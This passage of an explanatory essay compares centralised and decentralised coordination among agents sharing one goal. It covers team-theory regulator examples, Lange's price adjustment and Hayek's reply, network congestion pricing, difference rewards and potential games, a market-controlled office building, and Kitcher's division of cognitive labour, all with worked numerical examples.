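A real centre lies somewhere between full knowledge and none. Suppose each robot's report has a probability $r$ of reaching the centre in time, and the centre treats a missing target as zero. Its average loss is then

$$2-\tfrac{4}{3}r.$$

More generally, $r$ is the share of the targets' variance that the reports capture, so the formula also applies when every report arrives but is vague. Full information would lower the centre's loss by 4/3, from 2 to 2/3, and reports that capture a share $r$ of the variance lower it by $4r/3$. The separate robots lower the loss by 1 using only their own knowledge, so the centre does better only if $r$ exceeds 0.75.

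For other strengths of coupling, the separate robots lose $2k/(1+k)$, the fully informed centre loses $2k/(1+2k)$, and the centre wins if

$$r > \frac{1+2k}{(1+k)^2}.$$

| Coupling $k$ | Loss of separate robots | Loss of a fully informed centre | Share of knowledge the centre needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

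When the coupling is weak, a centre is worth having only if it receives almost all of the robots' knowledge. When the coupling is strong, a centre with quite poor reports can do better than robots deciding separately, because a robot that can't tell what its neighbour is doing has to stay close to the normal setting and makes little use of what it sees. The company's objective has the same form in every row. The better arrangement depends on the coupling and on how much of the robots' knowledge reaches the centre.

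The share of the agents' knowledge that a centre needs also depends on the number of agents. For two agents, it is exactly one minus the fraction of the loss that remains in Moeller and Krishnamachari's calculation for agents drawing on a common resource. When the two penalties are equal, their sixteen agents are left with about 47 per cent of the loss, so a centre would need only about 53 per cent of their knowledge, compared with 75 per cent for two agents.

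The threshold also lets us quantify Hayek's complaint about delay. Suppose that each target changes gradually, so that its values an hour apart have a correlation of 0.9, and that the correlation falls by the same factor with each further hour. A perfectly accurate report that is one hour old then captures $0.9^2$, or 81 per cent, of the variance, and a two-hour-old report captures about 66 per cent. With $k=1$, a centre can work with the one-hour-old report but not the two-hour-old one. With $k=4$, even a four-hour-old report is good enough, because it still captures 43 per cent.

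Robots that decide separately do much better if they tend to face the same conditions. If the two targets have a correlation of 0.9 and $k=1$, each robot can estimate its neighbour's target from its own and move about 91 per cent of the way towards its own target. The robots' average loss falls from 1 to about 0.18.

### Sending the reports to the robots

So far, the centre has received reports and the robots have received nothing. Suppose instead that the robots send the same reports to each other, and that each knows whether its own report got through. Each robot can then work out what the centre would have ordered and adjust its own setting for anything that its report failed to convey. With $k=1$, the average loss is

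$$1-\tfrac{1}{3}r,$$

which is lower than the centre's loss for every $r$ below 1. If three quarters of the reports arrive, the centre loses 1 and the robots lose 0.75. The same holds when the coupling is strong. With $k=4$ and half the reports arriving, robots that never communicate lose 1.6, the centre loses 1.44, and robots that exchange reports lose 1.24.

Team theory's best argument against a central controller is that the robots can do the centre's job themselves if they receive the same reports. The centre's advantage in the table comes from combining those reports. The robots can combine them equally well, and each can also use knowledge it hasn't shared. If the reports contain everything, the two arrangements perform equally well.

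But the advantage has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Each robot has to process reports from every other robot whose actions affect its own, and solve the problem for the whole group. If all the robots affect one another, this takes far more messages than reporting to a hub, unless they can broadcast. They also need the same beliefs about the odds, which Radner assumes in his definition of a team. If one robot assumes a different value of $k$, it will calculate a different joint plan and the two settings won't match.

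Companies have tried both arrangements. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) quotes the business historian Alfred Chandler, who thought that a firm of many units without a managerial hierarchy was little more than a "federation of autonomous offices". The paper contrasts his view with the approach of Alfred Sloan at General Motors, who gave division heads wide authority. In 1923, Sloan set up a committee where engineers from different divisions could exchange information, but the divisions still made the decisions.

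Alonso and colleagues' own model has the two regulators' trade-off between suiting local conditions and matching each other. Its managers aren't a team, however, because each cares more about his own division's profit. As matching becomes more important, headquarters gives less weight to local conditions, so the managers exaggerate and their reports become less informative. By contrast, managers who decide for themselves listen to each other more carefully as matching becomes more important, to avoid an expensive mismatch. Alonso and colleagues find that separate decisions can therefore work better than central ones even when coordination is extremely important.

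For the regulators, a higher $k$ lowers the share of knowledge that the centre needs, but also the share it gets. Robots that all minimise the same loss have no reason to exaggerate, so this argument against a centre applies to robots only if they have separate rewards.

### The planner who writes the rules

The obvious objection is that somebody had to work out the rule "go half-way to your target" before the robots could use it. In the team that Pratt and Zeckhauser describe, a central authority works out the rules, and it must first assess the joint distribution of the agents' information, meaning how likely each combination of observations is.

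To write the rule for the regulators, the planner has to know the coupling, the average targets and how closely the targets move together. He doesn't have to know today's targets. They are the kind of knowledge Hayek meant by the particular circumstances of time and place, and that information stays with the robots.

The planner can also get some things wrong without ruining the result. Suppose he believes that the targets average zero when both average 1, one standard deviation higher. With $k=1$, his rule makes the robots lose 1.5 on average instead of 1, because they still see their own targets and move towards them. A centre that chose the settings itself, with the same mistaken belief and no reports, would lose 4.

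A mistake about the coupling is more serious. If the planner writes the rule for $k=1$ and the true value is 4, the robots move too far from the normal setting and lose 2.5. The correct rule would lose 1.6, and leaving both regulators alone would lose 2. Separate robots with a bad rule can therefore do worse than robots that ignore everything they see. The objection is right that a team that decides separately depends heavily on somebody understanding how its members' actions interact.

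The robots' rules don't have to come from a planner above the team. If both robots know the loss and the odds, each can solve the same problem and arrive at the same pair of rules. They can also reach these rules in steps, with each robot repeatedly choosing its best rule in response to the other's latest one. Suppose each robot wrongly expects its neighbour's average setting to be above zero. With $k=1$, each round halves the error, so seven rounds reduce it to less than one per cent of its original size. With $k=4$, each round removes only a fifth of the error, so this takes twenty-one rounds. Strong coupling slows the robots' search for their rules and also makes it harder to act on local knowledge.

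This method can work without a common probability model. Basar (1985), in *An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models*, studies two decision-makers with quadratic objectives and different probability models. He gives conditions under which there is exactly one pair of decision rules where each rule is the best response to the other, and an iterative method that converges to that pair.

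The regulators are an easy case, however. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* contrasts Radner's linear rules with a proof by John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as such problems grow. A planner writing rules for separate agents would face the same difficulty. Engineers often look for good rules by training the agents together before letting them act separately, which again centralises some of the work.

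The planner may not need to tell each agent the whole objective, just as each robot in Belabbas's formation knew only some of the distances. He notes that it isn't feasible to give every part of a power grid the complete layout. But agents can also know too little. In one formation problem, he reports, they could hold a shape steady only if they knew more than their own selfish objectives.

As with rulings on trade-offs, the strength of the objection depends on how often someone has to revise the rules. If the damage to the lines changes every hour but the coupling between them changes only once a year, the company can write the rules each spring. If rerouted power also changed the coupling every hour, and the robots couldn't measure the change themselves, the company would need nearly the same reporting and speed as if it chose the settings centrally.

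## How prices and rewards can steer separate agents to one goal

If the coupling between robots changes every hour, a company can't keep rewriting their rules, but it can keep the rules fixed and send the robots updated coordinating signals. A coordinating signal is a short message, such as a price or a reward, about how an agent's action affects the shared objective. The agent combines the signal with its local information and chooses its own action. Somebody still has to produce the signal, and some signals require much more knowledge to produce than others.

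### Lange's trial and error

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), Oskar Lange answered Mises that a planning board could announce the missing prices of machines and raw materials and then correct them. People would still choose their jobs and spend their incomes freely, so markets would go on setting wages and the prices of consumer goods. The board would list prices for everything else firms use. Managers would treat the listed prices as fixed and follow two rules: produce at the lowest average cost, and expand until one more unit costs as much to make as it sells for. The board would raise a good's price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand. Lange thought the board could start from any prices.

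Such a board has to see shortages and surpluses. It doesn't have to know what caused them, or how any factory works.

Lange's managers follow rules instead of competing for profit, which makes them more like a team than Hayek's tin users. Abba Lerner, another economist on Lange's side of the debate, criticised a colleague in *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937) for starting from perfect competition. Lerner thought the principle that matters is marginal opportunity cost, meaning the value of what the last unit of a resource could have done elsewhere. He found competitive markets appealing only because they follow that principle. If he was right, robots that own nothing and have no rivals can still use prices, as long as the price of a crane reflects the value of the other jobs it could do.

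### The rule as a calculation

Engineers now use Lange's rule, which they call dual decomposition. Suppose three repair tasks share 10 crane-hours and have weights of 1, 2 and 2, which measure how much each task matters to the company. The goal is to maximise the sum of weight times log(share) across the tasks. The logarithm makes each extra hour on a task worth less than the one before.

Only the limit of 10 hours couples the tasks. To separate them, put a price $p$ on each hour and add it to the objective:

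$$\sum_i \big(w_i \log x_i - p\,x_i\big) + 10\,p.$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of task $i$ and $x_i$ is its share. For any given price, each bracket contains only one task's share, so a separate agent can deal with each task. It takes more hours until the value of a little more, $w_i/x_i$, equals the price. It therefore asks for $w_i/p$ hours. Somebody then adds up the requests and corrects the price:

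$$p_{\text{new}} = p + 0.05\,(\text{total demand} - 10).$$

| Round | Price | Total demand | Task with weight 1 | Each task with weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 6.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 8.57 | 1.71 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 9.77 | 1.95 | 3.91 |
| Limit | 0.50 | 10.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

The final shares are the best possible ones. At any non-negative price, the expression above, with every agent choosing its favourite share, is at least the best score the company could achieve with 10 hours, so it sets a ceiling on the score. If demand is below 10, cutting the price lowers the ceiling, and if demand is above 10, raising the price lowers it. The rule therefore keeps lowering the ceiling until demand is exactly 10, where the actual score equals the ceiling.

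Mises thought nobody could find the limiting price, which is 0.5 here. One more crane-hour would add roughly that much to the score (an eleventh hour adds 0.48).

Now suppose a hospital loses power and the weight of the first task jumps from 1 to 6. At the old price the agents ask for 20 hours, 10 more than are available. The correction adds 0.05 × 10 to the price, which becomes 1, and the requests fall to 6, 2 and 2. The other two agents have given up half their hours without knowing about the hospital. Hayek's tin users respond to price in the same way, but here all the agents serve the same score, so coordination by price doesn't depend on each of them wanting a profit.

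Whoever sets the price needs to know only the number of hours available and the total demand, so the agents can keep their weights to themselves. But the weights must be on a common scale, which the price can't provide. The company has to tell its agents how a power cut at a hospital compares with one at a bakery, or the crane will go to the agent that most overrates its own job.

In one round, the agents also wanted 20 crane hours when only 10 were available. They must either settle the price before anyone moves a crane or accept some rationing until then.

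### When the price doesn't settle

In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange admitted that his earlier essay had assumed the process would converge on the right prices, which it may not. The step of 0.05 suits the crane example unusually well because, near the right price, it removes almost the whole error in one round. A step of 0.01 removes only about a fifth of it. With a step of 0.12, the price never converges, and total demand ends up alternating between about 14 hours and 6. The board therefore also needs to know roughly how strongly demand reacts to price.

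Sometimes no right price exists. Suppose two agents each have a task that is worth 10 if it gets two crane-hours and nothing otherwise, but only three hours are available. Both agents ask for two hours if the price is below 5 per hour and for none if it is above 5. At exactly 5, each is indifferent between two hours and none. Somebody has to choose which task gets the hours, which is one reason a centre may prefer to allocate hours directly. The crane calculation avoids this problem because shares can be of any size and each extra hour is worth less than the last.

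### Hayek's reply

Hayek answered Lange and another socialist economist, H. D. Dickinson, in *Socialist Calculation* (1940), also a chapter of his book *Individualism and Economic Order*. He granted that trial and error would find the right prices if conditions stayed constant. But conditions always change, so what matters is how fast a method adjusts.

Hayek expected the board to be slow. It could act only after firms had reported and officials had checked the reports and resolved contradictions. The new prices would then have to reach every manager, who would need prices for possible substitutes as well as for the things he already used. Hayek thought the board would in practice publish complete lists at fairly long intervals. He complained that Lange never settled how long, writing in one place of correcting prices at the end of an accounting period and in another of correcting them constantly.

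In the crane example, if the board learns of each round's demand one round late, the largest step that still lets the price settle falls from just under 0.1 to just under 0.05. A board with old reports must therefore correct its prices in smaller steps, which slows it further.

Hayek's second complaint was that the official prices would be as coarse as a central office's statistics, with only one price for each class of goods. A manager who knew of a local bargain could not use it. No one could justify spending extra to relieve a sudden local shortage either, because the official price would not yet reflect it.

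Hayek's third complaint concerned goods that firms make to order, such as ships, buildings and much machinery. Nobody makes the same ship twice in a month, and the possible builders and buyers differ each time, so there is no steady supply and demand for a board to balance. The board would have to review the estimates of every possible builder and buyer. He expected this to lead to endless delay or approval without real scrutiny.

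He also compared Lange's system to an army in which each soldier moves only on command and exactly as far as headquarters orders. That is unfair to Lange, whose managers would receive prices from the centre and choose their own quantities and methods.

The complaints about speed and coarseness apply mostly to an office where clerks set the prices. Software could keep a separate price for each of twenty cranes in each hour of the week, 3,360 prices in all, and correct them every second. One-off jobs are harder to price, even for software. If only one crane can reach a certain tower, and only once, there are no earlier rounds to learn its price from. Designers can auction such a job, as some have done with language-model agents.

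Lange himself came to think that the argument was out of date. In 1967 he wrote that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age, slow and liable to oscillate, but worth keeping for problems too big for any machine. But a computer can solve the equations only after somebody has collected the data for them. Lange's original scheme was attractive because nobody had to collect that data, and Hayek noted that Dickinson had already dropped the idea of solving equations because the data kept changing.

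### A price for every cable

The internet has a problem like Lange's but no planning board. Its links are cables and radio channels of limited capacity, and one sender's data may cross a dozen of them. Nobody has a complete list of who is using which links.

Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan (1998), in *Rate control for communication networks*, showed how each link could set its own price. A link looks only at its own traffic and charges more when it is busy. A sender sees only the sum of the prices along its route, and adjusts its rate $x$ by the rule

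$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \kappa\,\big(w - x \cdot \text{sum of prices}\big),$$

where $w$ is the sender's weight and κ sets how fast it reacts. The rate stops changing when $x$ equals $w$ divided by the sum of the prices, just as each crane task asked for its weight divided by the price. The three mathematicians proved that the rates settle where they maximise the sum of weight times log(rate), less a cost for congestion. In another version of their scheme, the links correct their prices gradually, much as Lange's board would.

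For example, a network might have two links in a row, each able to carry 6 units. One long flow crosses both links, and each link also carries one short flow. All three flows have a weight of 1. The best rates are 2 for the long flow and 4 for each short one, with a price of 0.25 on each link. The long flow gets less because it uses capacity on both links and is charged the price of each.

If damage halves the capacity of the second link, its price rises to about 0.58. The long flow drops to 1.27 and the second short flow to 1.73. The first link now has spare capacity, so its price falls to 0.21 and its short flow rises from 4 to 4.73. The first link's price responds only to the drop in its own traffic and needs no information about the damage.

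Internet engineers used a similar method before the theory existed. Since the late 1980s, computers sending data have sped up gradually and slowed down sharply when packets (small bundles of data) go missing, so a lost packet acts as a crude price. Later researchers showed that rules of this type also come close to maximising a total benefit, though not quite the one above. News of congestion takes a fraction of a second to reach the sender, and the longer it takes, the more gently the sender has to react, as with the late reports in the crane example.

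This is the best working answer to Hayek's doubts about speed. But it doesn't address the fact that internet users have no common goal, a difficulty Hayek didn't have to consider. A sender that ignored the signals could take more than its share. The scheme needs somebody to write the sender's rule and most senders to follow it, which is easier to arrange for a team of robots with one owner than for the public.

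### Pricing effects as well as resources

Robots can help or hinder each other without using up any shared resource. Grassi extends the idea of a price to such cases. His planner signals to each agent how fast the system's loss would fall if that agent did slightly more and the others stayed as they were. The agent then subtracts its own cost of doing more.

His example is an assembly line where two agents' contributions should add up to a target of 10. The loss is the square of the shortfall. The first agent has a private cost equal to the square of its contribution, and the second has none. Both start from zero and change their contributions by a tenth of the signal left after costs.

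At first the signal is strong and both agents contribute 2. After three rounds, the first agent has reached 3.04 and the second 4. The shortfall is now small enough that the first agent's private cost outweighs the signal, so it starts to contribute less while the second keeps contributing more. In the end the first contributes nothing and the second supplies all 10, which is the best arrangement, even though the planner never learns that the first agent has the higher cost.

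However, the planner must understand the coupling, whereas Lange's board can observe a shortage without understanding it. Grassi finds that when the loss is a sum over all agents, the safe step shrinks as their number grows, so ten times as many agents take roughly ten times as many rounds.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

Many choices aren't a matter of slightly more or slightly less. A sensor watches one site or another. Credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the joint result, then needs another method. The computer scientists David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed the difference reward. Let $G$ be the score of the whole system. Agent $i$ receives

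$$D_i = G(\text{with } i) - G(\text{without } i),$$

where everybody else's actions are the same in both terms.

Suppose $G$ is the number of sites with at least one sensor watching. If two sensors watch site 1 and one watches site 2, then $G = 2$. Removing either sensor at site 1 leaves $G$ unchanged, so each gets a reward of 0. Removing the sensor at site 2 lowers $G$ by 1, so its reward is 1. If a sensor moves from site 1 to an unwatched site 3, its reward rises from 0 to 1, and $G$ rises from 2 to 3.

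When agent $i$ changes its action, the score without $i$ stays the same, so $D_i$ changes by exactly as much as $G$. An agent therefore can't raise its own reward without raising the common score. A more obvious scheme, in which the company pays each sensor 1 for watching any site, lacks this property because neither sensor at site 1 would gain by moving.

Giving every agent $G$ itself as its reward would also satisfy the condition. Wolpert calls this the team game. Its weakness is that the other agents' choices obscure the effect of each agent's own. Suppose a thousand agents each make a choice that adds 1 to the score or subtracts 1, and 999 of them choose at random. The remaining agent changes the score by 2 when it switches its choice, but the others make the score vary by about 32 in either direction. The agent would have to try each option about 2,000 times before the difference was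 twice its standard error. A difference reward cancels everything the others contribute, so one trial of each option is enough. Wolpert reports that in many experiments private rewards of this general kind led to scores up to orders of magnitude higher than the team game did, though he also identifies some fairly rare conditions in which these rewards should do badly.

The agents now have different rewards and don't need to know what $G$ is, but they still share an objective in the sense that matters to the company, which still judges them by $G$ alone.

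However, somebody has to calculate the score of a situation that never occurred. This is easy for the sensors, since each one only has to check whether another is watching the same site. For the repair fleet, it would mean estimating how many hours of outage there would have been if robot 7 had stayed in its shed, which takes a good model of the network. Without robot 7, the other robots would also have seen different things and later done different jobs. The formula ignores this by holding their actions fixed.

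Simultaneous moves cause a separate problem. If both sensors at site 1 move to site 3 at once, they duplicate each other there and leave site 1 uncovered, so $G$ is still 2. Agents that follow difference rewards therefore have to take turns or move only some of the time.

### Why taking turns can stop too early

In game theory, a potential game is one in which a single quantity, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the idea its standard form in 1996. Difference rewards produce a potential game whose potential is $G$, and Grassi's pricing scheme produces one whose potential is the negative of the loss.

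Suppose the agents take turns, and each moves only if the move raises its own reward. Every move then raises $G$, so the agents can't return to an earlier arrangement. If there are only finitely many arrangements, they must eventually reach one where no agent can gain by moving alone, and there they stop. As with the two switches, this final arrangement can be a poor one or the best one.

Suppose two sensors each watch one ordinary site, so $G = 2$. A third site is worth 5, but only if both sensors watch it, because fixing a position takes two bearings. A sensor that moves there alone gives up a reward of 1 and gains nothing, so both stay where they are, even though $G$ would be 5 if they both moved.

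If the sensors can only duplicate each other's work, the loss is limited. Suppose each sensor watches one site, and each site has a fixed value that counts once however many sensors are there. If the best arrangement covers a site that the actual one misses, the sensor that ought to be there could move and collect the site's whole value. Since it doesn't, it must already be earning at least that much. Added up over all the missed sites, the value the team misses can't exceed the sum of its rewards, which can't exceed $G$. The team therefore always gets at least half of the best possible score.

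The agents can end up with exactly half the best possible total. Suppose sensor A can reach sites 1 and 2, sensor B can reach only site 2, and each site is worth 1. If A is at site 2, it gains nothing by moving to site 1, and B can't add anything. The total is then 1, but it would be 2 if A covered site 1 and B covered site 2.

The sensors that need two bearings have no such protection, because each is worth more when the other is present. They would still stay put and collect 2 even if the prize were 500 instead of 5. The guarantee therefore fails when agents have to change their actions together, which is where a central planner is most useful. Occasional mistakes can help, because if one sensor moves to the third site by accident, the other can raise its reward from 1 to 5 by following it. But a team that makes random moves to find better arrangements also loses reward on the many moves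 that don't lead to one.

### A hundred offices on one pipe

Bernardo Huberman and Scott Clearwater reported in the 1990s that a market among software agents could cool an office building better than conventional controllers. They argued that a central controller could do the job if it had a perfect model, but that in practice only partial, local information was reliable. Fredrik Ygge and Hans Akkermans criticised their claim in detail in *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (1999).

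They simulated a building with 100 offices along a single cold-air pipe. Each office could take at most half of the cooling that reached it, and the rest went on to the next. A quarter of the offices faced each point of the compass, and the outdoor temperature varied between 22 and 35 °C. Like Huberman and Clearwater, they scored the system by how much the gap between actual and chosen temperature varied from office to office, with lower scores being better.

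When each office had its own controller and cooling was unlimited, no temperature was off by more than 0.06 °C. When cooling was scarce, the offices near the inlet got what they needed and those at the far end got too little. The shared limit meant that the cooling available to one office depended on how much the others used, and controllers that measured only their own office's temperature couldn't account for this.

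Huberman and Clearwater's market did at least ten times better. Ygge and Akkermans confirmed this and then removed the market piece by piece. Taking out the money made no difference, and neither did making the bid prices independent of temperature. Taking out the auction altogether made the result about ten times better still.

Part of that last improvement came from a loophole in the score, which measured only differences between offices. A building could score well with every room unbearably hot, and without an auction, offices could give up cooling that no other office received. Ygge and Akkermans closed the loophole in their later designs. They had also found that the market worked because the agents shared crucial information before the auction began. Each agent used the average temperature and the average target for the whole building to make its bid, while the controllers that the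 market had beaten had data only from their own offices.

So Ygge and Akkermans gave ordinary controllers the same averages. Each office's controller now corrected the cooling according to how far that office's error exceeded the average error. This was simpler than Huberman and Clearwater's market and did about ten times better. They call it central control, but the centre only collects the temperatures and sends every office the same average, leaving the office controllers to set the cooling.

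They then designed a market in which agents started with only local data. Each office calculated φ, the change in cooling it would want if there were no shortage, and sent an auctioneer the change it would accept at any price $p$. In the simplest case this is φ − $p$/2. The auctioneer can only redistribute cooling, so the changes must add up to zero, which happens when $p$/2 equals the average of φ across the offices. If three offices want changes of 3, 1 and −1, the average is 1, the price is 2, and they get changes of 2, 0 and −2.

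Each office therefore gets its own wish minus the average wish, as it would with the controller that uses averages. Ygge and Akkermans proved that the two schemes are equivalent if every office has similar thermal properties and no valve is fully open or shut. They summarised this as "local information + market communication = global control". This result also requires agents that don't try to manipulate the price, a price at which demand equals supply, and a score that is the sum of the agents' separate contributions.

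In this building, then, the price conveyed the average to each office. Broadcasting the average directly worked just as well, and Ygge and Akkermans warn against claiming that markets must work best wherever information is scattered. They still prefer markets because designers can add or remove an office without rebuilding the system, and because the price shows which resources are scarce.

The auctioneer also received more information than Lange's board would have. Each office sent it the rule φ − $p$/2, so it could work out every office's φ and could have issued the cooling orders itself. Lange's board would have seen only total demand, which doesn't show which office is too hot.

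## Agents with one goal and different world models

The two robots that set neighbouring voltage regulators could match their settings only because they held the same beliefs about how the lines affected each other. Prices don't remove the need for such beliefs. A robot can learn from a high price that others want the crane, but not whether a breaker will hold. Agents with one goal can therefore disagree about what will serve it. Their disagreement can make the group more likely to succeed, but it can also lead well-meaning agents to work against each other.

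### A minority that is probably wrong

In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines that at noon on 23 April 1787 one experiment shifted the odds from 51 to 49 for phlogiston to 51 to 49 against it. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all of them would have changed sides as soon as they heard the result. Kitcher thinks a "philosopher-monarch" who directed all research and wanted only the truth would have called this a bad use of chemists and wanted people working on both theories, because the odds were so close.

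Kitcher's other example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move a continent. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher claims only that geology was better off than it would have been if everybody had given up, not that du Toit was being reasonable.

Kitcher distinguishes a scientist's aim of holding true beliefs herself from the aim that the scientific community eventually hold them. A scientist with the second aim might agree to work on a theory that she and all her colleagues consider inferior, because somebody should. Kitcher regards this as an altruistic ideal, rather different from what philosophers usually mean by rationality, and he looks for other motives that might lead scientists to make the same choice. A team in Radner's sense meets this ideal by definition,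 since every member has the group's payoff.

### Ten researchers and two methods

In a numerical illustration of Kitcher's argument, ten researchers want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods, at most one of which is right. If $n$ of them use the more promising method, it succeeds with probability $0.7n/(n+2)$. If $m$ use the other, it succeeds with probability $0.3m/(m+2)$. Each extra person on a method raises its chance of success by less than the one before. Because the methods can't both succeed, the group's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

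Kitcher compares high-minded chemists with "ruthless egoists" who want only the prize for the discovery. Everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so each researcher's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it.

| On the favourite | On the other | Group's chance of success | Prize chance, favourite | Prize chance, other |
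|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 | 0.058 | – |
| 9 | 1 | 0.673 | 0.064 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.710 | 0.070 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.724 | 0.078 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.725 | 0.088 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.714 | 0.100 | 0.043 |

If each researcher picks the method more likely to work, all ten choose the favourite, and the group succeeds with probability 0.583. Egoists, who each maximise their own chance of the prize, do better. If all ten start on the favourite, one of them can raise her chance of the prize from 0.058 to 0.1 by switching to the other method, and a second will follow. Once eight are on the favourite and two on the other method, anyone who switched would lower her own chance, so they stop there, and the group succeeds with probability 0.710.

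Researchers who share the goal reach a group chance of 0.725 if each chooses the method where she adds the most to that chance. With eight people on the favourite and two on the other method, the eighth person on the favourite adds only 0.016, whereas a third person on the other method would add 0.030. She moves, although this lowers her own chance of the prize from 0.070 to 0.060. One more person follows, for a gain of less than 0.001, and the group settles at six and four, the best possible split, without anyone assigning people to methods. Because each method has diminishing returns, moving one person at a time can't leave the group stuck at a worse split here.

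Michael Strevens developed the idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which treats any scheme of scientific rewards as a way to allocate effort. One scheme he considers, Marge, rewards scientists for their marginal contribution to their project's chance of success. In the example, it would produce the split of six and four, for the same reason that Wolpert's difference rewards keep private gain in line with the common score. Scientists actually work under the priority rule, which gives the credit to the first to make a discovery and little or nothing to everybody else. Strevens argues that this rule also comes close to the best allocation, especially where repeating a discovery would add little.

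The argument depends on the first discovery being correct. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that many findings may turn out to be wrong, and that the priority rule discourages scientists from checking them. This is less of a problem for a team with a shared goal, because checking a doubtful result helps the team reach that goal even if it earns no credit.

Prize-seekers can also get stuck on one method when the other needs several people to have much chance of success. Suppose twenty researchers choose between two methods. Each method needs five people to reach its full chance of success, which is 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other. On the curve Kitcher uses for such cases, one person gives a method about a tenth of its full chance, and two people give it about a third. When all twenty use the better method, each has a 0.035 chance of the prize. Anyone who switched alone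 would have only 0.031, so nobody switches. If two switched together, each would have 0.053, and others would then follow until fourteen used the better method and six used the other.

Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can help science, since the head of a laboratory can move several people at once. In this example, though, it is the private prize that creates the need for a boss. A researcher who cared only about the shared goal would leave alone, because the favourite has fifteen people more than it can use. (She would have no reason to go first if one person working alone achieved nothing at all, as with the sensors that needed two bearings.)

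Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions inside and outside science help determine who works on what, so real scientists don't divide up their work only by watching one another.

### What the researchers have to see

Each of the ten researchers has to know how many others are using each method. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, think this is unrealistic in all but the smallest fields, and they tested what happens when scientists lack that knowledge. They scattered 500 simulated scientists over a square 35 units wide, with opposite edges joined. Distance represented the difficulty of communicating. There were two projects of equal value, but one needed more people. Each scientist counted the colleagues within a certain radius and chose the project where she would add most. They took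 turns in random order for ten rounds.

When all the scientists could see each other, they divided themselves well, and most took the harder project. As the radius within which they could see each other shrank, more of them chose the easier one. At 12 units or less, a majority worked on the easier project, which was a serious misallocation, and below 7 units nobody worked on the harder one. A radius of 12 units covers about 37 per cent of the square, so the scientists divided themselves badly even when they could see about a third of their colleagues.

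These scientists took no account of colleagues they couldn't see, so the easy project always looked short of people. A simple remedy might be to post the two totals where everyone can read them, much as Ygge and Akkermans broadcast the average temperature to a hundred offices. This would inform the researchers without directing them. Researchers who know the odds and the size of the group can manage without the totals. If each of the ten tosses a weighted coin and chooses the favourite with probability 0.6, the group's average chance is about 0.709.

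Researchers who can see how the group is divided between methods can lower its chance of success by all responding at the same time. All ten might notice that nobody is using the second method, calculate that moving would add 0.089, and move together, which would reduce the group's chance to 0.25. They need to take turns or hold back at random, as agents following difference rewards do.

Muldoon and Weisberg also dropped the assumption that everybody knows each project's chances, and again found that scientists ended up on the wrong projects. How much this matters depends on how the researchers act on their mistaken beliefs. If all ten had the odds reversed but still went where they thought they would add most, four would work on the favourite and six on the other method. Their chance of success would be 0.692, which is worse than 0.725 but far better than the 0.583 they would get if they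 correctly identified the favourite and all worked on it.

If nobody can see how the group is split between the methods, or nobody looks, differing beliefs can divide it instead. A single researcher who wrongly thinks the second method is better raises the group's chance from 0.583 to 0.673 by acting on her mistake. If opinion divides evenly, the chance is 0.714. This is a small example of Kitcher's case for du Toit. The protection depends on researchers holding different opinions. If all ten wrongly prefer the second method and follow that preference, the chance is only 0.25.

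Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found a related benefit in a different simulation. Mavericks, who explore on their own, made the followers around them more productive, so a mixed population was ideal in many fields. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, calls differences between world models "distributed error detection", because each person notices risks that others miss. He offers this as a theory and a research programme, and the simulations are better evidence for the idea than his argument is.

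### How much evidence to share

Agents who exchange evidence tend to end up agreeing, so a group that benefits from disagreement might do better to share less. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found this in simulations. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor describe and re-run them in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017).

The simulated agents are like doctors choosing between two drugs. They know the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that it is slightly better or slightly worse than the old one. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better, and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better. After each round, she updates her belief by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected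 to. Prescribing the old drug produces no evidence about the new one, so if every doctor goes back to the old drug, the group stops learning and never finds out that the new one is better.

In a batch of 1,000 trials, the new drug will by chance fail more often than it succeeds about 46 per cent of the time, even though it is the better drug. If all the doctors share results with each other, they all see such a batch at once and may all give up on the drug. If they are connected in a ring, so that each hears from only two others, a few are likely not to see the bad results and to carry on testing. Zollman compared rings, wheels and fully connected groups of three to ten agents, and every possible network of six. Groups with more connections settled on an answer sooner but were more often wrong.

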